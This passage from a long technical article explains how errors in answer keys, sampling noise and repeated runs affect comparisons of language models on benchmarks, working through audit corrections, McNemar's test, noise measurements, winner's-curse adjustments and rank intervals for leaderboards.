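Suppose experts audit 200 of the 1,000 items. On average, 12 of the 200 have a wrong key. A answers 10.2 of these correctly and gives the keyed answer on 1.2, so correcting the key adds 9 marks, or 4.5 points, and raises A from 85.2% to 89.7%. B answers 5.4 correctly and gives the keyed answer on 6, so it loses 0.6 marks, or 0.3 points, and ends at 85.4%.

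The method remains valid when models share mistakes with one another or with the key, because it measures the distortion directly and never uses agreement as evidence of correctness. But it needs a random sample and auditors who get the answers right. If the auditors share a misconception with the models, the corrected scores will reflect it.

The correction to the gap is less precise than these averages suggest. Its standard error depends on how much A's adjustment minus B's varies across the audited items. This difference is zero on every sound item. On a wrongly keyed item it can be anything from −2 to 2, with an average of 0.8. If the two models' answers to these items are unrelated, the square of the difference averages 1.975. Over all items, the difference has a mean of 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.048 and a variance of 0.06 × 1.975 − 0.048² = 0.116. The standard error is therefore √(0.116/200),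 or about 2.4 points.

The expected correction is therefore 4.8 points, with a standard error of 2.4. Adding it to the measured gap of −0.5 gives A a lead of 4.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 9.0. If the ranking only has to hold for these 1,000 items, the standard error falls to 2.2 points because the experts have already checked a fifth of them, and the bottom of the interval moves just above zero. Even then, about half of all such audits would fail to establish which model ranks higher.

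An auditor who cares only about the gap can estimate it much more precisely with the same effort by reviewing only the items on which the two models' answers differ. When both models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the item adds nothing to the true gap. If the models err independently and each item has four options, their answers differ on about 226 items here. Checking all of these would give the gap exactly, and checking a random 200 would leave a standard error of about 0.4 points. This method avoids the bias of rechecking only the items that one model failed, because it covers every kind of item that can affect the gap. However, it does not give either model's accuracy, and the number of items to check grows as more models are compared.

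### When to use which

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a large random audit, prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as the Rogan-Gladen formula, and that the two are equally precise only if the marks are perfect. For A and B, with 200 audited items and separate rates for each model, the standard errors are about 1.9 and 2.1 points with the Rogan-Gladen formula and 1.7 for each model with prediction-powered inference. These figures don't include the chance variation in which items the benchmark contains.

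A refined version called PPI++ starts from the average true mark on the audited items. It then adds λ times the average key mark on the unaudited items minus the average key mark on the audited ones, with the subtraction done first. Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the unaudited items. Choosing λ to minimise the variance gives less weight to a poor key. For A, this reduces the standard error from 1.7 to about 1.4 points if there are many unaudited items. Using only the 200 audited items would give 2.1.

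The differences are much larger for weak judges. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, using people's votes as the truth and AI judges as the source of error. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and let each method see a random 10% of the votes. The 90% intervals for the share of comparisons that Claude won had these average widths:

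| Method | Width of interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

The Rogan-Gladen intervals are almost useless here because they are too wide for a share, which can only lie between 0 and 1. The formula's variance grows with 1/J², and the judges had a J of only 0.14 to 0.46. The choice of method matters much less when the answer key has a J near 0.8 or 0.9.

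Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, defend the Rogan-Gladen formula for cases where the audited responses are not a random sample of those being scored. In one of their simulations, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and the model's true accuracy is 50%, so the expected score is 60%. If the audited responses come from an older set on which 75% were correct, the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out in that set, so prediction-powered inference makes no correction and leaves the score at 60%. The Rogan-Gladen formula recovers the true accuracy, (60 − 30)/(90 − 30) = 50%.

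This advantage depends on s and α being the same in both sets of responses. Lee and colleagues consider this plausible when the same AI judge marks both sets with the same instructions. The assumption is harder to defend for an answer key, because s and α then depend on how a model answers the wrongly keyed items, as they do for A and B. A random audit with prediction-powered inference is therefore safer for a benchmark. The Rogan-Gladen formula is more useful when the only available audit covers a different mix of right and wrong responses.

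Lee and colleagues also calculate when it is better to ignore the judge and use only the human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the Rogan-Gladen formula to be more precise than the human labels alone, even with unlimited AI judgments. None of the seven AI judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

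### Re-ranking database agents

The largest published reordering comes from BIRD, the text-to-SQL benchmark. Jin and Zhu drew 100 random items from its development set, corrected 48 of them and ran 16 AI agents on both versions. The agents' ranks changed by five places on average and by up to nine. The rank correlation between the original and corrected rankings was 0.32.

Many of the corrections changed more than the answer key. Jin and Zhu changed the reference query in 41 items, rewrote 19 questions and corrected 17 of the background notes that come with the questions. They also added rows to the database for six items on which a wrong query had happened to give the right result. A change in an agent's score could therefore come from a clearer question rather than a better key, so they also tested the agents on a version in which people had corrected only the reference queries. The table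 gives each agent's score, with its rank in brackets.

| Agent | Original | Only the key corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1) | 69% (13) | 71% (7) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2) | 71% (7) | 69% (11) |
| GSR | 66% (4) | 75% (3) | 68% (13) |
| CHESS | 62% (7) | 80% (1) | 81% (1) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14) | 70% (10) | 75% (5) |

The scores of all 16 agents give a correlation of about 0.4 between the original ranking and the ranking with only the answer key corrected. Correcting the key alone therefore changed the ranking almost as much as correcting everything.

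CHESS rose partly because the original key had marked some of its correct queries wrong. CHESS went from wrong to right on 12 items where only the reference query changed, and on 11 of these its original query already matched the corrected reference. On five of the 12, the annotators had forgotten to make the reference query count each entry only once. SFT CodeS-15B, which fell from 56% to 52%, had made the same mistake on two of those five and lost those marks when the key was corrected.

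Luck must explain some of the movement, because 100 items is a small sample. Jin and Zhu report that the original order on these items has a correlation of 0.85 with the order on the full development set. Suppose the corrected order matches its own full-set order equally well, and that correcting the full set would not change its order. If luck affected the two 100-item orders independently, their correlation would be about 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72. Some of the luck affects both orders, since they use the same items, so the correlation should be higher than that. For 16 agents, a correlation of 0.72 corresponds to a typical (root mean square) move of 3.4 places, and a correlation of 0.32 to a move of 5.4 places.

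The changes in score support the same conclusion. On average, about 24 of an agent's 100 marks changed, 16 for the better and eight for the worse. If every agent stood to gain the same amount from the corrections, chance would give their gains a standard deviation of at most about 4.9 points. The actual gains ranged from −4 to 19 points, with a standard deviation of 7.9. By either calculation, chance could account for up to about 40% of the squared movement, so a substantial part of the effect is real.

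The size of that effect is uncertain, though. With 16 agents, an approximate 95% interval for the correlation of 0.32 runs from −0.2 to 0.7. Individual ranks are even less reliable. After the full correction, the ten agents ranked from 5th to 13th are within 7 points of one another, and GSR fell nine places even though its score rose by two points. CHESS's position is more secure because it came first or joint first in all four corrected versions that Jin and Zhu tried, but these versions all used the same 100 items.

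### MMLU-Redux and the platinum benchmarks

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. More than 9% of the questions in the resulting set, MMLU-Redux, had faults. Weighting the subjects by size gives an estimate of 6.49% for MMLU as a whole, which counts unclear questions as well as wrong answers.

For the five subjects with the most faulty questions, Gema and colleagues compared models' ranks before and after deleting those questions. In Virology, where 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth among ten models to share first place with three others. The ten models scored between 86% and 93% on the 43 sound questions, a difference of three questions. Llama's apparent rise from 16th place to first compares its rank on a longer leaderboard with its rank among these ten.

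Errors in the answer key cannot explain another large change, GPT-4's fall in Human Sexuality from 91% on all items to 43% on the sound ones. A model that misses 9% of all items can miss 57% of the sound ones only if fewer than a sixth of the items are sound, and 43% of the items were sound even in Virology. More likely, the model refused to answer or the grading went wrong in one of the two evaluations. MMLU-Redux is good evidence of how many items are faulty, but these comparisons provide little evidence of how the errors affect the overall ranking.

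The platinum benchmarks have a different limitation, which is that an easy benchmark may have too few mistakes left to rank the best models once its key is clean. On the 274 GSM8K questions left after cleaning, 11 of the 24 models that Vendrow and colleagues tested made between one and three mistakes each. Removing bad questions also greatly reduced the number of apparent mistakes on some other benchmarks. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, the average model's mistakes fell from 56.2 to 9.9, but on high-school mathematics questions from MMLU they fell only from 20.5 to 19.5, because there were few faults to remove.

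### Confident learning and ImageNet

Most of this work follows a method that Northcutt and colleagues applied in 2021 to ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. Their algorithm, confident learning, starts with the probabilities that a classifier assigns to each label on examples it was not trained on. It uses these to estimate what share of the dataset has each combination of true label and given label. The shares for combinations where the two labels differ add up to the estimated share of errors.

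If that share is 5% in a set of 10,000 examples, the algorithm flags the 500 whose given label looks least plausible. It ranks examples by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. In the final version of the study, crowd workers checked the flagged examples and confirmed label errors in 51% of them on average, which put the error rate across the ten datasets at 3.3%. The true rate may be higher because nobody checked the unflagged examples.

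Confident learning assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label. This is reasonable for photographs, where a tiger is more likely to be mislabeled "cheetah" than "flute", but it makes little sense for multiple-choice questions, where the letters A to D have no fixed meaning.

Correcting labels can greatly change how networks rank on the corrected items but barely change their overall ranking. The order of the networks almost reversed on the 1,428 relabelled ImageNet images, but these made up only 2.9% of the test set. If the correction changes one network's score on those images by 40 percentage points more than another's, the gap between their overall scores changes by only 1.2 points, and many of the networks were further apart than that.

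### Why some corrections change the order

When researchers replace wrong reference answers, a model's score rises if it gave the right answer to those items more often than the wrong answer in the key, and falls if it did the reverse. Two models change places only if the lower-scoring one gains more on the higher-scoring one than the original gap between them. Even a large number of errors won't change the ranking if they affect all the models equally.

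The revision of Humanity's Last Exam described earlier changed the question or answer in about a quarter of the items, but the seven models' gains were within 3.7 points of one another and none overtook another. The order on ImageNet-Hard also stayed nearly the same, despite its many wrong labels. In the text-to-SQL study, by contrast, the changes in score spanned 23 points, while the agents' original scores had spanned 17. GSM8K's ranking changed easily because many models had almost the same score. The physics rankings changed mainly because the old graders had marked some models much more harshly than others.

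Corrections are therefore most likely to change the order when a leaderboard mixes systems that have learned the annotators' habits with systems that haven't. The text-to-SQL results give some support for this. The four agents that use models fine-tuned for the task gained an average of 2 points from the full correction, while the other 12 agents gained 10 points. With only the key corrected, the gains were 3.5 and 9.5 points, respectively. But the fine-tuned models are probably also weaker in general than GPT-4o, which ten of the other agents use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

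Even a correction that barely changes the ranking can overturn other conclusions. Guo compared the accuracy of 22 models trained on images and text together on ImageNet-Hard with the accuracy predicted from their results on ordinary images. The models fell 3.7 points short of the prediction with the original key but exceeded it by 2.1 points with the corrected answers. On the human-corrected images from ImageNet alone, the shortfall shrank from 12.5 to 8.4 points.

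## Deciding whether a gap between two models exceeds the noise

A corrected score still comes from a limited set of items, and usually from a single run of each model. A lead of one or two points can therefore be luck, even when the answer key is perfect. Another set of items might have favored the other model, and the same model can answer an item correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Adding items reduces the effect of both kinds of luck but doesn't fix errors in the key, which have to be accounted for separately.

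### Separate and paired comparisons

Current practice in measuring luck goes back to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger supply of similar ones. If two models answered different items, or if only their overall scores are available, the standard error of the gap is

√(SE(A)² + SE(B)²).

A model that scores about 85% on 1,000 items has a standard error of 1.13 points, so the gap between two such models has a standard error of 1.60 points. The gap must exceed 1.96 × 1.60, or about 3.1 points, before its 95% interval excludes zero.

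Two models that answered the same items allow a more precise comparison, because only the items on which their marks differ affect the gap. Let b be the number of items on which only the first model gets the mark, and c the number on which only the second does. On n items the gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²)/n).

The squared term is negligible when the gap is small. If the marks differ on 12% of 1,000 items, the standard error is √(0.12/1,000), or 1.10 points, and a gap of about 2.1 points is enough to exceed the noise. If the two models' marks were unrelated, they would differ on 25.5% of items, and pairing would not reduce the standard error. In practice, the same items tend to be hard for different models, so pairing usually helps.

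If the true lead equals the 2.1-point threshold, chance pushes the measured lead below it about half the time. Miller therefore recommends calculating in advance the lead that a benchmark would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors, or about 3.1 points in the paired example. With Miller's own illustrative figures, a benchmark needs about 969 items to detect a 3-point lead 80% of the time.

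### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, turns the paired comparison into a question about coin tosses. If two models are equally good, each item on which their marks differ is as likely to favour one as the other. The test statistic is

z = (b − c)/√(b + c),

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level.

In the running example with 60 wrong reference answers, Model A scores 85.2% and Model B 85.7%. Suppose their marks differ on 119 of the 1,000 items, 57 in A's favour and 62 in B's. Then z is −5/√119, or −0.46. The p-value, the chance that two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven, is 0.65, so B's lead is no evidence that B is better. With 120 differing items, the split would have to be at least 71 to 49 to be significant at the 5% level.

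The formula approximates the coin-toss probabilities with a normal curve, which is less accurate when few items differ. An exact version adds up the probabilities themselves, but its p-values tend to be too large. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. In one of their examples, 16 of 161 cancer patients gained a complete response after further treatment and six lost one. The p-value is 0.033 with the normal curve, 0.053 with the exact test and 0.035 with mid-p.

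Fagerland and colleagues also calculated how often each version of the test finds a difference where none exists, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At the 5% level, the exact test did so 2.0% of the time on average. The normal version averaged 4.3% but reached 5.4% in the worst scenario. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%.

AI researchers still use the exact version. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,006 programming problems, applies it to pairs of leading models. It found no significant difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in writing proofs that programs are correct (p = 0.45). As the paper notes, this doesn't show that the two are equal. Comparing many models at once needs further adjustments. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's formulas to that case.

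### How much of the noise comes from repeated runs

The largest measurements of these effects come from Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Wang divides the noise into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Data noise comes from the draw of items, since a model has a better chance on some than on others. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same item. If a model with an average score of 85% always gets the same 85% of items right and the rest wrong, all the noise is data noise. If it has an 85% chance on every item, all the noise is prediction noise. With one run, the total variance per item is 0.85 × 0.15 in both cases, so the standard error of a single score already includes both kinds of noise.

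Averaging K runs of each model divides the prediction variance by K and leaves the data variance unchanged. If two thirds of the 0.12 variance in the paired example is prediction noise, ten runs would lower the required gap from 2.1 points to 1.4, but even unlimited runs could not lower it below 1.2. The evaluator has to average the marks within each item before calculating the standard error, because treating ten answers to one item as ten separate items would make the result look far too precise.

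Wang measured the noise for every pair of models on each of many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in all. This all-pairs comparison shows whether a benchmark has a typical noise level or whether particular pairs behave differently. On most benchmarks the total noise was highly predictable. For two models with similar accuracy p, the paired variance per item was close to

p(1 − p),

which is also the variance of one model's marks. The standard error of a paired gap is therefore about the same as that of a single score. At 85% accuracy, the rule implies that the marks differ on about 12.75% of items, close to the 12% used above.

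Wang explains the pattern with a simple model in which each item has a chance u of a correct answer, the same for both models. Two independent attempts then get different marks with probability 2u(1 − u). If u follows a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, which places most items near 0 or 1, this probability averages p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the difference between the two marks. If the marks were unrelated, that variance would be twice as large.

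The rule has exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score close to random guessing are noisier, much as if their answers were unrelated. Two comparisons on SWE-bench Verified also did not fit, because one system filtered another's output instead of producing a fresh answer. All the measurements come from benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, so the rule may not hold for other kinds of score.

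Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, which makes averaging worthwhile. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives the gap that two typical models with about 50% accuracy need for a significant result:

| Comparison | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Separate, one run | 11 points |
| Separate, averaged runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
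| Paired, averaged runs | 2–4 points |

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, data noise typically produced less than half as much standard error as prediction noise. Removing all the prediction noise would therefore cut the required gap by more than half.

The gain was larger for two closely related models, both trained from the same partly trained model, that Wang compared on SWE-bench Verified. Prediction noise contributed a standard error about six times that from data noise. With one answer per task, the paired comparison gave a z of 1.7, which is not significant. Averaging the results of five consecutive saved versions of each model raised it to 3.5. This is close to the 3.6 expected from the formula. Relative to a data variance of 1, the prediction variance is 36, so averaging five results would reduce the total from 37 to 8.2.

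Separating data noise from prediction noise with only a few runs requires a correction, because averaging K answers still leaves 1/K of the prediction variance. On MATH500 with five runs, Wang's estimates of data noise were off by about 70% without the correction.

Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, doesn't reduce noise the way averaging repeated runs does. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found mostly prediction noise (variation between runs) at a temperature of 0.8 and mostly data noise (variation between questions) at 0.2, with about the same total. Miller had warned of this in 2024. A model that is only slightly more likely to give the right answer than a wrong one will give the right answer every time at temperature zero. The variation between runs then becomes a fixed difference between questions, which averaging more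 runs can't remove.

Some evaluators make the opposite mistake and report an interval based only on the variation between runs. Wang criticises the original Terminal-Bench paper for this. Such an interval is appropriate if the benchmark contains every problem of interest, but when the items stand for a wider skill, it omits the uncertainty from which items happened to be chosen.

Averaging over repeated runs can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60% chance of answering each true/false question correctly and the other with a 61% chance. Enough runs will make the difference between them significant, even though both would score 100% if each gave its most common answer.

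### Items that come in groups

All these formulas assume that items are independent draws. Many benchmarks contain several questions about one passage or the same question translated into several languages, so they provide less information than the item count suggests. For one model on DROP, a reading test, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points after allowing for shared passages.

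To calculate the standard error of a gap, the evaluator takes the difference in marks on each item, subtracts the average difference, and adds up the results within each group. The evaluator then squares the group totals, sums them, takes the square root, and divides by n, the number of items. Pairing removes difficulty that both models share, so grouping may matter less for a gap than for a score. It still matters if one model is consistently better on some passages.

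Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of a word problem from one template. One model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions each. The usual formula multiplies the standard error by

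√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.74, the multiplier is 2.8. The observed increase was even larger, mainly because the 100-template samples used up much of the available supply and so varied unusually little.

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, but ρ, the correlation between results on tasks from the same project, was typically just 0.034. Even so, drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of from the whole benchmark raised the standard deviation of the score from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Results from two projects give little information about variation between projects. When Qiu estimated that variation by resampling the two projects, the 95% intervals contained the full-benchmark score only 53% of the time. Taking ρ from other systems' earlier results and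 using it to widen the ordinary interval raised this to about 95%.

### Small benchmarks

The normal approximation is unreliable on small benchmarks. If a model answers all 20 items correctly, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval, introduced earlier for audits, runs from 84% to 100%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested normal-curve intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), on simulated benchmarks with known accuracies. With 100 independent items, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Intervals were also too narrow for paired comparisons and grouped items, and the problem was worse with fewer items.

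A normal interval can mislead when two models' marks differ on only a few items. Suppose they differ on four of 20 items, all in favour of the same model. The gap is 20 points, and the 95% normal interval runs from 2.5 to 37.5, which excludes zero. But if each model were equally likely to win each of those four items, one model would win all four one time in eight. The exact p-value is therefore 0.125, and the mid-p value is 0.0625, so neither is significant at the 5% level.

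Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals for single scores and Bayesian methods for comparisons. Their Bayesian analysis starts with every accuracy equally likely, then updates those probabilities using the results. It can give the probability that one model is better than another. Many readers mistake a p-value for this probability.

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their title suggests. Miller relies on a large number of questions, and they accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands. The dispute is over mid-sized benchmarks. Wang considers the approximation adequate above about 100 items, while Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a safe size. Since the alternatives take almost no computation, there is little reason to use the approximation on a benchmark of 100 items.

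### What the key adds to the gap

None of these intervals allows for errors in the key. As before, e is the share of wrongly keyed items, and w and r are the rates at which a model gives the keyed answer and the right answer on them. Then

true gap = measured gap + e(w(B) − w(A)) + e(r(A) − r(B)),

where each gap is A's figure minus B's. In the running example, B gives the keyed answer 40 percentage points more often than A, and A gives the right answer 40 points more often than B. Each term contributes 0.06 × 40, or 2.4 points. Together they turn a measured gap of −0.5 into a true gap of 4.3.

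Neither term depends on the number of items. Adding items while keeping everything else the same would shrink the sampling margin but not the distortion.

| Number of items | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling margin, in points | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Distortion from the key, in points | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

With about 37,000 items, B's half-point lead would be statistically significant about 80% of the time, even though A is more accurate. Repeated runs have the same effect, because they narrow the interval around the wrong gap.

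Errors in the answer key greatly distort the gap between two models only if the models respond differently to the wrongly keyed items. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found the same pattern in simulations of medical tests. An imperfect reference test strongly biased the difference between two new tests only when one tended to share the reference's errors and the other did not.

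An e of 6% is close to the share of faulty MMLU items given earlier, though that share includes unclear questions. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) applied the same expert labels to 5,984 items and found that 4.7% of those in science, technology and mathematics were faulty, compared with 7.0% in other subjects.

### Calculating the noise floor

The noise floor for a pair of models is the sampling margin plus an allowance for errors in the answer key. If the evaluator knows only a limit on how far those errors could shift the gap, the allowance is the full limit. If an audit has estimated the shift, the evaluator corrects the gap by that estimate and allows only for the remaining uncertainty.

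| Knowledge of the key | Estimated lead of A | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| No audit, e assumed to be 6% | −0.5 | 14.1 |
| Random audit of 200 items | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Every reference answer corrected | 4.3 | 2.1 |

Without an audit, the evaluator has to assume a value for e, perhaps from audits of similar benchmarks. Errors in the answer key can shift a gap by up to 2e, as shown earlier, which is 12 points here. Adding the sampling margin of 2.1 points means a gap must exceed 14.1 points to count as evidence, so B's half-point lead doesn't show which model is better.

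A less cautious evaluator might assume that w and r each differ by no more than 10 percentage points between the models. The limit on the distortion then falls to 2 × 0.06 × 10, or 1.2 points, and the floor falls to 3.3 points. That assumption may be reasonable for two versions of the same model, but it would be badly wrong for A and B, whose rates differ by 40 points.

A random audit of 200 items helps little if the auditors record only how many reference answers are wrong. Twelve errors in 200 are compatible with an e of up to 10.2%, which would raise the floor to 22.5 points. The audit becomes useful when the auditors also re-mark both models' answers. On average this gives the correction of 4.8 points described in the previous section. The correction has a margin of about 4.2 points because only a fifth of the items were checked. Chance in the choice of audited items is unrelated to chance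 in the original draw, so the two margins combine as

√(4.2² + 2.1²) = 4.7 points.

A's corrected lead of 4.3 points falls just short. The audit has changed which model appears better but has not settled the matter.

With a fully corrected key, only the sampling margin remains. The corrected marks differ on 122 items, of which A gets about 82 right and B about 40. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0001, so A's lead is very unlikely to be luck.

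This calculation leaves out ambiguous items and grader errors. If a grader rejects one model's way of writing answers more often than the other's, adding items doesn't remove the resulting distortion either, so it needs a separate allowance.

### Checking the items that separate two models

An evaluator who cares only about A and B can check just the items they answer differently. Suppose their marks differ on about 120 items and, when both are marked wrong, they give the same answer only as often as chance predicts. Their answers then differ on about 160 items, fewer than the 226 in the previous section, which assumed that the models' mistakes were unrelated. Checking these 160 gives the same gap as checking all 1,000, so it lowers the floor to 2.1 points with less work than the random audit of 200.

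About 34 of the 160 items that the two models score differently on, or 21%, have a wrong reference answer, compared with 6% of the whole benchmark. The other 26 errors raise or lower both scores equally, so they don't change the gap. As two models improve, they usually differ on fewer correctly keyed items, so the review takes less work.

If only the marks are available, reviewers can still check the roughly 120 items on which the marks differ. They will miss items where the two models gave different answers that were both marked wrong, but one was right. In this example, missing those items would only change the corrected lead from 4.3 points to 4.2.

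The review has to cover both the items that favour A and those that favour B. If B's developers contest only the items where A alone was marked correct, B's false lead grows from 0.5 to 1.1 points, even if every correction is right. If A's developers contest only the items where B alone was marked correct, A's lead becomes 4.7 points, which is too large. Stopping the review as soon as the preferred model moves ahead creates a similar bias. In a fair review, the reviewers fix the list of items in advance, don't see which model gave which answer, and check every item on the list or in a random sample from it.

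The reviewer must also be independent of both models. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* describes four studies that rechecked disagreements between a new DNA-based test for gut infections and older laboratory methods. All four used another DNA-based method for the recheck, which was likely to favour the new test. The recheck generally supported the new test where only that test had found an infection, but more often supported the older methods where only they had found one. An AI reviewer from the same family as one of the two models could introduce the same bias, even if the models' names were hidden.

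## Putting intervals on a whole leaderboard

A noise floor is enough to judge one comparison between two models, but a leaderboard with 173 entries contains 14,878 pairs. Most readers look first at the top entry, which is probably there partly by luck.

### Why the top score is too high

Suppose ten models, each with a true accuracy of 79%, take a test of 500 tasks. Each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the models' marks vary together as much as Wang found to be typical, the best of the ten scores will be about 2 points too high on average. This bias, known as the winner's curse, arises because sorting by score puts the luckiest model first. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, show that it can also invalidate the usual confidence interval around the winner's score.

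*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulates two models with true accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The worse model wins 43.4% of the time. The winning score averages 51.51%, while the winner's true accuracy averages 50.28%, so the winning score is 1.23 points too high on average. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes this bias from the bias relative to the best available option, which here is 51.51 − 50.5, or 1.01 points. The 1.23-point figure matters to someone about to use the winning model.

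To estimate the inflation on a real leaderboard, Xu and colleagues rank the models again on random samples of the benchmark's own tasks. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, each sample has 268, drawn with replacement, and every model keeps its original marks on the drawn tasks. For each sample, they record how far the winner's score in that sample exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. They average these excesses, multiply by √(268/500) because smaller samples are noisier, and subtract the result from the top score. The same calculation gives an adjustment for every other position.

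Samples of the full 500 tasks would underestimate the inflation when the leaders are nearly tied. Some of their gap is luck, but resampling treats all of it as real, so the lucky model wins too often. Smaller samples add enough noise to outweigh small gaps, but they can also obscure real ones. When the two simulated models are 10 points apart, the method subtracts 0.18 points, although the true inflation is only about 0.01.

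On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, the two leaders tied at 79.2%. The adjustment lowers that score by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The size of the adjustment is approximate, since a robustness check with three ways of sampling the tasks put it at 1.12 to 1.20 points.

Xu and colleagues tested the method by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the method reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. On the full benchmarks, the adjustments range from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest is for a LiveBench instruction-following test with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation requires about four times as many tasks.

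### From resampled rankings to tiers

The same samples show how often each model takes each rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders come first in 30.5% and 29.0% of samples, and the model in third place comes first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues summarise each model's ranks with an interval that contains at least 80% of them. The interval runs from 1 to 6 for both leaders and from 1 to 7 for the third model.

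They then group models into tiers. Going down the leaderboard, a model joins the current tier if its rank interval and those of all the models already in the tier have at least one rank in common. Otherwise it starts a new tier. The leading tier has 13 models, whose intervals all contain rank 6.

A model can be in this tier without plausibly being the best. The two models tied for ninth place are in it, but their intervals run from 5th to 21st place. The tier also grows with the chosen percentage, to 15 models with 90% intervals, 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%.

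### Testing many gaps at once

If nine models were equally good, testing each of the 36 pairs separately at the 5% level would produce 1.8 false differences on average. Holm's procedure keeps the chance of even one false difference below 5%. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, July 2026) applied this correction to a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant: GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B (1.3 points), Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B (1.0) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o (0.8).

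The three pairs failed narrowly. The published scores imply uncorrected p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029, so each gap would be significant if tested alone. After the other 33 pairs had passed, the correction required the smallest of the three p-values to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. Only total scores were available, so Chandrahas had to use a test designed for models scored on separate sets of items, and calls the count of three an upper bound. If pairing halved the variance, as Wang's rule suggests, all three gaps would be significant even after the correction.

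### Why error bars are not enough

Many leaderboards print one error bar per model, which doesn't show that the uncertainty in the gap between two scores depends on which models are compared. Suppose three models each score about 85% on 1,000 items, with error bars of 2.2 points either way. Two are versions of the same model, and their marks differ on 4% of items, so a gap of 1.2 points between them exceeds the noise. The third model's marks differ from theirs on 20% of items, so the gap between it and either of them must be 2.8 points to exceed the noise.

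Checking whether two bars overlap is also too strict a test. Two bars of equal length stop overlapping only when the gap is 3.92 standard errors, but a gap of 1.96 is enough in a typical paired comparison. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports the share of neighbouring models whose intervals don't overlap. That share is useful but probably understates how many neighbours the benchmark can tell apart.

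Medical statisticians give similar advice about hospital league tables. According to *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data*, a guide for studies of joint replacements, confidence intervals for the ranked values do not describe the uncertainty of the ranks, which has to be calculated separately.

### Rank intervals

One way to calculate a rank interval is to count significant wins and losses. If three of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and seven are significantly worse, its rank is between 4 and 8. A 95% interval can apply to one model chosen in advance, or to all models at once, which requires a stronger correction. *csranks* (2024) describes software for both. Rank intervals are often less informative when a ranking has more entries. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues)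 reports narrow intervals for the 50 most populous US commuting zones, ranked by social mobility, but much less informative intervals when every zone is included.

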